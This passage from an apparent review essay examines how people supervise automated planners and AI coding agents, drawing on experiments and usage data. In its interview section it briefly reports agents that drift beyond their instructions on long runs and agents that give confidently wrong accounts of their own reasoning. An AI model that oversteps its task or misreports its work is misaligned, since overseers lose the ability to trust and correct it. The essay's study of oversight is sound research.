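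The average time between people actually opening the plan display did not differ significantly with the starting interval, so they seem to have had a preferred pace that the prompts changed little. Utilisation and self-rated workload did not differ significantly either. Clare and colleagues conclude that operators used the dial to regulate their own workload. That is plausible, but the experiment had no group with fixed prompts, so the evidence is a comparison with the earlier study, which had shorter missions and in which people were using the simulator for the first time.

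Performance varied with the starting interval. People found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time in missions that started with a 30-second interval, and destroyed the most hostile targets in those that started with a 45-second interval. This is puzzling, since average workload and the average pace of reviews were about the same. The alerts may have distracted people who were not ready to review a plan. The missions also used different scenarios, which the researchers judged similar in difficulty. If each scenario was always paired with the same starting interval, a slightly harder scenario would produce the same pattern.

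The average interval people chose did not correlate with any measure of performance, and the dial brought no overall improvement. The result supports avoiding a fast default more than it supports any particular interval.

*Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that more replanning led to more destroyed targets but poorer tracking. The best pace of replanning may therefore depend on whether destroying targets or tracking matters more at the time, which can change during a mission.

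### Why fixed priorities become a burden

Most planners score plans with an objective function, a weighted formula like the one in the earlier route example. Designers usually set the weights beforehand, so when circumstances change, the operator has to correct plans one at a time.

Suppose the enemy spots the vehicles in that example with 15 minutes of the mission left, but the planner still keeps vehicle B offshore and proposes a new plan every 45 seconds. The operator must correct up to 20 plans. At ten seconds each, that takes up to 200 seconds, or 22% of the remaining time. An operator who could change the weight would only need to do it once.

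Designers cannot easily avoid the problem by writing a better formula in advance. Clare cites Howe and colleagues, who argued in work on scheduling for US Air Force satellites that a formula was unlikely to capture everything a person wants. People may not weigh factors in simple proportion, and the algorithm may lack some of the information they use. Clare also cites Hanson and colleagues, who found that people planning drone routes thought about tactical objectives more than numerical optimisation.

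### Changing the priorities during the mission

In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues tested whether operators do better when they can change the weights in the planner's objective function. They used OPS-USERS with 30 people, most of them students. For one group, the function was fixed. The other two groups could choose among five priorities: covering area, carrying out the operator's search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. One of these groups could select only one priority at a time, and the other could select any combination.

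A priority had a weight of 1 if the operator selected it and 0.05 if not, except for destroying targets, which had a weight of 0 if not selected. The researchers offered only two settings for each priority because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value. In the route example, selecting "avoid detection" would send vehicle B offshore and deselecting it would send the vehicle inshore, so the operator wouldn't need to know that the route changes at a weight of 0.6. However, two selected priorities always count equally, even when one matters more.

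Everyone ran two 20-minute missions. In the standard mission, the orders were to track all targets and destroy the hostile ones throughout. In the changing mission, new orders arrived every five minutes:

- search as much area as possible, and destroy nothing
- search two named areas, then track known targets, and still destroy nothing
- track targets closely, then save fuel, then destroy hostile targets
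- destroy all hostile targets

Overall, the three groups did not differ significantly in area covered, targets found, tracking or targets destroyed. The differences were in how people worked.

| | Fixed priorities | One at a time | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average changes to priorities per mission | None possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| Targets found in first five minutes of changing mission | Fewer | Most | Fewer |
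| People who destroyed a target while orders forbade it | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Accuracy in reclassifying unknown targets | Lowest | Higher | Higher |
| Self-rated performance and confidence | Lower | Lower | Highest |

Limiting people to one priority at a time worked well when the orders had one clear aim, as in the first five minutes of the changing mission. It worked less well for the later orders, because people had to keep switching among several aims. People with this limit changed priorities more than twice as often as those who could tick any combination, and four of the ten complained about it in writing.

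All three people who broke the rule against destroying targets were in this group. If the version had made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance of all three being in one particular group of ten. Clare and colleagues think the frequent switching gave people more opportunities for error, though they could not rule out inexperience or poor training. Only three people made this error, but it could matter more than a good score for finding targets.

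The evidence on workload is mixed. The groups did not differ significantly in utilisation, time spent comparing schedules or self-rated busyness. In the changing mission, people with fixed priorities were slower than both other groups to answer one chat question and slower than the any-combination group to answer another. The groups showed no such difference in responding to two requests to create search tasks, or in any response time in the standard mission. Adjustable priorities therefore did not measurably increase workload, but they also did not clearly produce the reduction expected from the argument about fixed weights.

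This may be partly because the orders changed only three times. An operator should gain more from correcting a mismatch at its source when the mismatch lasts longer and affects more plans. People with fixed priorities could also redirect the vehicles by adding search tasks.

Clare and colleagues also report better situation awareness among people who could tick any combination. These people answered more chat questions about the mission correctly than the one-at-a-time group (*p* = 0.013). They also answered more correctly than the fixed group, but that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057). Both adjustable groups were better than the fixed group at reclassifying unknown targets after receiving intelligence about them.

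Both measures and the response times relied on the chat window. Someone with more time to read messages would do better on all three, so they are not separate signs of a benefit. The questions were about the mission in general, so the answers do not show whether people understood the planner better or could predict its next move. Satisfaction with the plans did not differ between groups, and one person who could tick any combination still wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

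People found 11% more targets in the changing mission than in the standard one, whichever version they had. Clare and colleagues suggest that the new orders may have reminded people of their goals. The first order was also to put searching ahead of everything else, an instruction absent from the standard mission, and that alone could account for much of the difference.

In an earlier experiment that Clare reviews, Forest and colleagues told six people to plan drone missions that maximised the value of the targets and minimised mission time. An interface that did not let people change the weights produced the best plans by those two measures. But people gave the highest ratings to the interface that gave them the most control, and they said afterwards that they had also considered risk and other factors. The adjustable planner may therefore have served their goals better while scoring worse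 on the experimenters' goals. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whose judgement of risk should prevail.

### Showing plans, reasons and predictions

An operator who can change the planner's priorities still needs to know what the planner is doing. Agent transparency means showing people what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews controlled experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. It covers 17 papers, about half of them military, selected from 1,575 published between 2000 and the start of 2021. Each experiment compared displays that gave people different amounts of information about the automation.

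| Outcome | Better with more information | No difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | 5 studies | 4 | 0 |
| Accuracy of decisions | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Speed of responding to proposals | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Workload | 4 (lower) | Most of the others | 2 (higher) |

Only two of the five positive results for awareness were overall improvements. A third was limited to comprehension and projection, and the other two depended on the version of the display or how the researchers measured awareness. In one of those two, SAGAT scores improved but SART scores, which partly reflect confidence, did not.

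Adding information to the screen raised workload less than one might expect. Two studies found an increase. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the display. In the other, the increase was mainly in ratings of physical demand, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that a well-designed display can save effort by showing people what they would otherwise have to remember or work out.

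These counts don't show how large the benefits were, and the studies reported their statistics too differently for the reviewers to combine them. The studies had between 10 and 176 participants, and 12 of the 17 used people without expertise in the job. The search ended in January 2021, so the review does not cover explanations from today's AI agents, which can write at length about their own plans.

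The benefit depended on people's task and was clearest in the six studies in which they accepted or rejected proposals. In these studies, people generally became better at using correct proposals and rejecting incorrect ones, with no measured rise in workload. Five studies in which people supervised automation and sometimes took over showed a moderate benefit. The six studies in which people only watched showed no clear pattern, partly because researchers rarely measured performance when participants had nothing to do.

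When the operator of the sea search approves the first plan, the task resembles those in the proposal studies, so showing the planner's reasons should help. But if the vehicles then replan without the operator's approval, the operator is mostly monitoring, and the evidence that transparency helps is weakest for that kind of work.

The content of an explanation also seems to matter. In one study, a robot reported that it saw an obstacle on one side and was turning the other way. Adding that it was turning to avoid a collision did not improve people's awareness, presumably because they had already guessed the reason. But in a nuclear control-room experiment by Skraaning and Jamieson, operators reported better awareness when spoken messages told them why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. An explanation should therefore help most when it tells the operator something they cannot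 infer. In the sea search, "turning east to save fuel" would be more useful than "turning east to continue the search", because the operator may not know that saving fuel is one of the planner's goals.

Where the information appears may matter as much. In two of Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments, licensed operators received information about individual automated components, some of it beside those components on their usual displays. They responded faster to problems, detected more of them and found the work less complex. In a third experiment, an automated agent started up the whole plant, and separate displays showed its current step, its past actions and any alerts. The operators' awareness and workload did not change, but they detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked less information.

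van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that these operators could not watch both the plant and the agent, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. Of the experiments in the review, this third one is among the closest to supervising a planner that sets its own sub-goals, because the agent ran a long sequence of steps by itself. For the sea search, it favours showing the reason for vehicle B's turn next to the vehicle on the map, where the operator is already looking, over recording it in a separate log.

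## Experiments on noticing errors in automated work

An operator who knows the planner's reasons still has to notice its mistakes. Participants in Endsley and Kiris's experiment could tell that their expert system had stopped, but a planner that sends a vehicle down the wrong route keeps running, and the operator may not notice the error.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking an automated system too little because it seems to be working. NASA's aviation incident-reporting scheme called it "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance", arising from an unjustified assumption that the system is in order. Experimenters usually gauge it by counting how many of the automation's failures people detect.

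Automation bias means giving an automated recommendation more weight than the other evidence justifies. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation raised no alert. The sea-search operator makes an error of commission by approving an inshore route even though the map shows the radar's reach. Overlooking a drifting vehicle because no alarm sounded would be an error of omission.

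Complacency and errors of omission are hard to tell apart by observation, because in both cases nobody acts on a failure. A missed failure does not prove complacency, since someone who monitors three tasks and checks each as often as it deserves will still miss failures occasionally.

### Steady and varying reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Across two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail what appears to be the first of these experiments, with 24 people.

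The participants kept a target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and oversaw software that monitored four gauges. When a pointer drifted off centre, the software normally lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults.

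For some participants, the software's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of them and 9 for the other half. For the rest, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

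The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all eleven that followed. After the fourth block, people with varying software caught more than 80% of its misses, while people with steady software continued to catch only a small share. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off. The steady group then improved but did not match the varying group.

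Both groups received the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain the gap. The varying group also did not neglect the other two tasks to watch the gauges. The researchers suggest that people form a view of a system early on and have no reason to revise it if the system always behaves the same way. They were surprised that the steady rate itself made no significant difference. People whose software missed seven faults in every block were no better at catching them than people whose software missed two, though these subgroups were small.

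Participants also had little chance to learn that they were missing faults. An uncaught fault corrected itself after ten seconds, so a participant who looked at the gauge only afterward would have seen a normal reading and a green light.

In the experiment, people and software together did better when the software's reliability varied, especially after the shutdown. This does not mean designers should make automation less consistent, because better software can make up for a good deal of inattention as long as it keeps working. Over two blocks, the alternating software caught 23 of 32 faults. A person who caught 80% of the other nine would bring the total to about 30. Software that steadily caught 28 of 32 would reach the same total if its operator noticed only 55% of the remaining four.

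The other main result was that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, however reliable the software was. This suggests that the problem lay in how people divided their attention. The sea-search operator has the harder job of searching camera images while the vehicles move, like the two men in the eye-tracking study who rarely looked at the map during a search.

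A poor sub-goal can look much like a good one, though, whereas a pointer away from the centre of its gauge is wrong by definition, and anyone who looks at it can see that.

### Six coding tasks with planted defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied errors of that less obvious kind in *Looks Fine to Me*. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python used a coding agent to write six short functions for a fictional gym's software. The agent edited the file directly. Participants could read and change the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reread the requirements. Before they could hand in a function, it had to pass automatic checks whose contents they could not see. The researchers told them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

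Each participant received correct code in two of the six tasks. In two others, the code had a silent defect, which the automatic checks did not catch. In the remaining two, the defect was visible, because the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. The tasks came in two rounds of three, and participants saw their results from the first round before starting the second.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the defect.

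| Function | Silent defect | Resolved | Mean confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people who attended more than one class from the later lists | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Show each machine's status | Kept the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Kept a person's first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
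| Combine duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total each member's bill | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants were highly confident whether they had resolved a defect or missed it. All 43 misses had valid ratings, and in 34 of them (79%) participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for missed ones. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94.

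If every task with correct code or a visible defect ended in a correct solution, 171 of the 214 solutions (80%) were right, and a person who gave the high confidence rating of "4" each time would have been roughly justified on average. But a supervisor could not use such uniform ratings to decide which solutions to check again.

Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

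### Where the checking failed

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more to evaluate the code than run the required checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced each case through the logs and counted where the 43 misses occurred.

| What happened | Misses |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a real risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
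| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In the billing task, the code ignored refunds. General checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work, would not necessarily reveal this, and a sensible test such as entering a cancelled charge could also miss it. Entering a charge and an equal refund exposes the defect, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, a person has to ask what could be wrong with refunds in particular.

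More than half of the misses therefore came from general checks that could not be relied on to find the defect. People watching the gauges caught nearly everything when they had nothing else to do, but the programmers missed most of the silent defects even without a competing task. Freeing the sea-search operator from the camera images would help them notice a vehicle stuck in one place, but it might do much less to help them realise that a plausible route serves the wrong goal.

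Participants resolved 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They did extra checking in about 91% of cases in both rounds, but recognised the defect in 54% of cases in the second, up from 31%. Their confidence barely changed. Seeing their earlier results may have taught them what sort of mistake to look for, but practice could also explain the improvement, because everyone received this feedback.

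### After a visible failure

A visible failure should make people more suspicious of the agent's next task. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defective task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. A test that accounted for repeated results from the same person gave *p* = 0.046.

These results are weak evidence that suspicion fades after a single success, though that is the obvious interpretation. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The two groups also had different tasks, which matters because some defects were nine times as likely to be caught as others. The difference between the groups' results remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's average (*p* = 0.020), but each average came from only a dozen people.

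The article's counts are also slightly inconsistent. Elsewhere, it reports a 40% success rate for all 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure in the same round. That is 14 successes, but the counts of 12 and 1 add up to 13. One more success in the group of 11 would double that group's rate.

Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If a failure only sharpened people's attention for a while, the rate should have risen to 50% and then fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. If the true rate were 39%, the chance of at most one success in 11 independent tasks would be only about 4%. Perhaps the correct task made people more trusting than they had been at the start. But those six people also always met the silent defect last in the round, when they may have been tired or in a hurry, and they may have been weaker at finding defects.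 An experiment with many more people that varied the number of correct tasks after a failure could separate these explanations.

### Time on task, gaze and heart rate

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Rereading requirements, inventing an example and interpreting its result all take time. But only people who have found a defect need to repair the code and test it again, so some of the extra five minutes is a result of catching the defect rather than a cause of it.

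Time alone was not enough either. People spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the task about overlapping classes, where one person in 12 succeeded, and 6.1 minutes on the billing task, where nine did. A very quick review is a reasonable warning sign, but requiring reviewers to spend ten minutes would not supply the missing test.

Participants also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they resolved a defect (62%) than when they missed it (43%). The amount they typed or moved the cursor did not distinguish the two outcomes. They may have been reading and thinking during the pauses, though the logs are not enough to confirm this. Utilisation measures would tend to leave out these pauses.

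Ratings of thoroughness were more informative than ratings of confidence, but only when comparing one person's ratings with each other. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking as more thorough for the one they resolved, by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a defect may convince people that they have been thorough.

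Smart glasses recorded 147 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one point) per minute in successful tasks and 167 in unsuccessful ones, but this gap seems to have come largely from differences between people. The 16 people who had one successful and one unsuccessful task made about seven more fixations per minute when they succeeded. Fixation rate also doesn't show what a person is trying to find out, so someone looking for a refund error and someone skimming the same lines could have similar rates.

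Heart and breathing measures from a watch did not reliably differ between tasks where people caught an error and tasks where they missed one, or even between correct and faulty code. The measures changed mostly as people settled into the session. Dissanayake and colleagues averaged them over whole tasks lasting several minutes, which could have hidden a brief reaction at the moment of doubt.

In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) fitted 31 people with six kinds of sensor and repeatedly stopped a flight simulation to ask what they knew. The researchers scored their predictions of awareness on data they had held back, where 0 meant no better than guessing the average and 1 meant perfect. Their main model scored 0.36 for overall awareness and 0.26 for projection. It scored 0.00 for comprehension, which a person needs to spot a plausible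 mistake, though combining the sensors differently raised that score to 0.29. Brain activity and eye movements were clearly more useful than heart signals. Smith and colleagues doubt that such predictions are good enough yet to guide a system while someone is working.

### Vibration cues and ten seconds of quiet

Wang and colleagues tried to improve the signal instead of measuring the person, using a vibrating vest in their car and drone experiment at Cranfield University, introduced earlier. Each of the 18 people completed 18 trials, and the screens were off when they relied on the vest alone.

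In each trial, the car or drone moved by itself for about ten seconds. A sound then signalled the hazard, and up to three other vehicles closed in from about 50 metres away. They could come from eight positions around the car, or from 14 positions at three heights around the drone. The vest vibrated at a spot matching each vehicle's direction. For the drone, vibrations on the chest or abdomen also showed whether a hazard was above or below. Participants then reported, with no time limit, how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order.

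| Vehicle | Information | Awareness (SART) | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Screens | 21.28 | 4.74 |
| Car | Vest | 23.69 | 4.64 |
| Car | Both | 25.45 | 4.81 |
| Drone | Screens | 15.98 | 5.44 |
| Drone | Vest | 21.52 | 5.53 |
| Drone | Both | 21.52 | 5.79 |

Workload was higher with the drone than with the car, regardless of how people received the information. Across both vehicles, awareness was higher with the vest (*p* = 0.007) and with the vest and screens together (*p* = 0.004) than with screens alone. Only the combination significantly improved people's ratings of how well they understood the situation.

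Workload did not differ significantly between the three arrangements. Wang and colleagues conclude that vibration cues improve awareness without requiring extra effort. But they calculate that the experiment had less than a 40% chance of detecting a workload effect of the size they observed, so the cues could still increase workload modestly.

Participants also reported the hazards aloud, but the analysis covers only their self-ratings, not the accuracy of those reports. People with no view of the scene rated their own awareness higher than people with four camera feeds did, which is a little odd. The vest gave them the answer directly, and they may have felt surer because they had less information to sort through.

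The vest also had the location of every hazard, because the experimenters had programmed the hazards. A vest in real use could warn only of hazards that the vehicle's sensors and software had recognised. It could warn of a patrol boat approaching vehicle B, but not of B's own inshore turn.

The trials contain almost no quiet monitoring. Each person had eighteen ten-second periods of it, three minutes in total, and each period ended with a sound. Participants therefore had no time to lose focus and never had to notice unaided that something had begun. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and slower monitoring remains untested.

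Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues came much closer to those conditions in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. Their participants supervised simulated vehicles for four hours, and the system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants became less able to keep their attention on the task over the session, and they were distracted for almost half of it. Even so, they generally became faster at reacting to events that the system generated. People can evidently respond quickly to a prompt after hours of boredom, but this is little evidence of whether they would notice a problem without one.

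### From planted errors to rare ones

Experimenters plant errors because waiting for real ones would take too long. If a planner made one serious mistake every 100 hours, collecting 71, the number of silent defects in the coding study, would take about 7,100 hours of supervision. Planted errors can be made much more frequent. The gauge software failed two to seven times every ten minutes, and two-thirds of the coding tasks began with a defect.

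People are more likely to miss things that appear rarely, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, even though the researchers had told them the proportion. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. Taking a majority vote of seven people made the result slightly worse, because most people missed the same cells.

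The effect suggests that people would miss a larger share of silent errors on a long mission than in a laboratory, although sorting images differs from supervising a planner, and a rate of 10% is still far above one serious mistake in 100 hours. A better planner could increase that share further because its operator would see even fewer mistakes, though the total number of missed errors might still fall.

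Other differences could make real operators better at noticing errors. One participant in the coding study said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort, and Dissanayake and colleagues used unfamiliar functions that people saw for only a few minutes each. A naval officer who has run a hundred searches has more reason to check and a better idea of what to look for. The 39% success rate is therefore a poor estimate for any real operation, and even within the experiment it ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect.

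The reasons people missed defects are more likely to apply outside the laboratory than the rate at which they missed them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 695 failures in people's dealings with AI agents. In 152 of them, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people, and in 114 of those, the error was in a finished output that looked correct. The collection can include only errors that somebody eventually found, so it cannot show how common such errors are.

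In the other 38 cases, the agent carried the mistake into its later steps. The laboratory tasks did not include this kind of error, because each faulty function stood alone and each missed gauge reading corrected itself. On a long mission, an early mistake about which areas the vehicles have searched would affect every later plan. Those effects might eventually make the mistake easier to notice, but the operator would then have more to undo.

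## Interviews and usage records from people who supervise coding agents

Developers who use coding agents at work largely decide for themselves how much to supervise, whereas in most experiments the researchers decide. In interviews, developers explain their choices, and usage records show what they approved, rejected and interrupted. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *AI Coding Agents* (2026). Between May and July 2026, 90% of them used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily.

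### Setting a coding agent to work

A developer typically gives a coding agent its pre-mission specification in several parts. At the start of each session, the agent loads a file of standing instructions that describes how the project is organised and which practices to follow. Permissions determine what the agent may do without asking. For example, it might be free to edit the project's files but need approval to run other commands. The developer then describes the task and, if it is large, agrees a written plan with the agent. The agent then reads files, edits code and runs tests, choosing each step based on the last, until it finishes, it stops to ask a question or the developer interrupts it.

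Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures this division of labour in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. These percentages are approximate because a language model identified and classified the decisions. The agent made the remaining planning decisions, so it was choosing some sub-goals as well as individual steps.

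On average, each prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. The figures were 12 actions and 3,200 words for people the model rated as experts in the task, and five actions and 600 words for novices. The experts, who were best able to judge the agent's work, therefore had the most output to review per prompt.

### Four kinds of oversight work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All but one used agents several times a week, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. They described four kinds of oversight.

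| Kind of oversight | What developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Control set in advance | Wrote standing instructions and listed forbidden actions | They knew little about how the agent worked and felt they had little control over it |
| Joint planning | Drafted a plan with the agent, split up the task, sometimes wrote the key piece of code | They could not tell how much detail the agent needed |
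| Live monitoring | Glanced at logs and noticed unusually long runs | An agent that had gone wrong was hard to redirect |
| Later review | Read the changes, ran tests, asked for summaries or diagrams | They had not written the code, and had to review it again after every fix |

These categories emerged partly because the interviewers asked what developers did before, during and after a run. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, which is a more informative finding. In Sheridan's terms, they put much of their effort into planning and teaching, partly to reduce later reviewing and repair. Some spent a long time configuring their agents, while others kept the default settings.

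Joint planning was hard because developers did not know in advance what an agent would fail to infer. One said that an agent asked to code a journey from X to Y with a break at T might write a fixed route through T, when the developer wanted an adjustable setting for the length of the break. Agents could also overlook requirements that experienced programmers take for granted, such as security and ease of maintenance, if nobody stated them. But spelling everything out takes effort. One developer kept telling the agent to write in Python even though that seemed obvious, and another wondered when so much guidance would outweigh the benefit of using an agent.

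These unstated requirements are much like the sea-search operator's implicit goals, but developers can test a small piece of code soon after the agent writes it and correct the instructions. The operator may not discover a missing goal until a vehicle is within range of the radar.

### Why live monitoring was rare

Most of the developers never deliberately read the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked usually skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because developers gave agents small tasks, so the agents finished quickly and checking the result was easier than watching the work.

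Reading speed is another obstacle. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, while an average adult reads about five. Reading everything an agent writes would therefore take six to nine times as long as the agent took to write it. At the same reading speed, the average 2,400 words of output per prompt would take ten minutes to read.

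Developers also had reasons to doubt that watching the agent would help. One estimated that the agent's account of its own reasoning was wrong about 10% of the time, and said that it always sounded confident. Another found that a misdirected agent did not recover after a correction, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. If a correction means starting over, catching a mistake early saves only the time left in the run, which is little when a run lasts a minute but could be a lot when it lasts an hour.

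Some developers relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run or conversation. One noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent might start doing things nobody asked for.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, although on different teams. Because of this and the small tasks, the interviews are a poor guide to how often people watch longer runs. Developers may also have changed their habits since 2025 as agents have improved.

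### Taking the plan as a record of the work

Developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterward, and they had found ways to shorten that review. Several treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. One looked only at the plan and the final result, saying, "I don't care what it does in between." A plan is much quicker to read than the code, and a developer who helped write the plan already understands it.

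This shortcut can fail because an agreed plan records only what the agent intended to do. If the agent meets an obstacle and changes its approach, the plan may no longer describe its work. The interviewees knew that agents sometimes strayed from their instructions, and the risk should be greater on long runs, which give agents more chances to depart from the plan. An operator who approved the first plan for the sea search would have the same problem if they later used it to judge where the vehicles had been.

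Some developers accepted code because it passed its tests, although the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* had also passed automatic checks. Others skimmed summaries, or trusted the agent when the subject was new to them. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". This is close to the problem Bainbridge described, in which a human monitor can inspect a decision but lacks the knowledge to judge it.

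How carefully people reviewed code also depended on its purpose. One developer approved every line of code that was part of a larger system, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how it worked. Another let an agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair given the volume of code, but they did not measure how many mistakes people missed as a result.

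### Longer runs, fewer approvals and more interruptions

Usage records cover many more people than interviews can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code changed with experience. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could have all actions approved automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

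Interruptions also increased with experience. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed much less than the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January. The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed to it, as well as better models.

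The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A language model sorted its reasons for stopping, and these were the most common:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct it or supply missing technical context | 32% |
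| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The agent returned some decisions about sub-goals to the user by offering a choice between approaches. This can replace some monitoring, but only if the agent identifies which decisions matter. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

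### Selective monitoring or later correction

Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approvals and interruptions as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop checking every action and instead watch for signs that they need to step in. The interruptions suggest that these users are still monitoring the agent.

A less favourable interpretation is that experienced users review less and stop the agent later. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one before it happens. With auto-approval, the same person has to interrupt the agent, perhaps after it has already acted. Interruptions could therefore increase even if people were paying less attention.

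A rough calculation suggests that the switch to auto-approval doesn't fully explain the rise in interruptions. Suppose that the chance of an interruption depends only on whether auto-approval is on, and that the share of turns with it on rises from 20% to 40%. For interruptions to rise from 5% to 9%, people would have to interrupt 21% of auto-approved turns but only 1% of the others, and a difference that large seems unlikely. Experienced users may monitor more actively, but they may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic notes. People who reach 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start.

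Interruptions are not always a sign of good monitoring. Only about a third supplied a correction or missing context. If that share applies to experienced users, they did this in about 3% of turns. Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

Both interpretations probably describe some users. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how soon people stepped in after a mistake and how many mistakes they never noticed, and they can't learn either from counts of approvals and interruptions.

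Measures of human involvement can also be misleading. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of Claude Code records by a company that sells software for measuring engineering work, found low human involvement in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of shorter ones. But it defines a turn as ending when a person next gives input, so a turn can become very long only without input. The records also did not show whether a user was interrupting the agent or adding helpful context. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. A developer who watched such a run without giving input would appear no more involved than one who was away.

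### Do reviewers become less careful?

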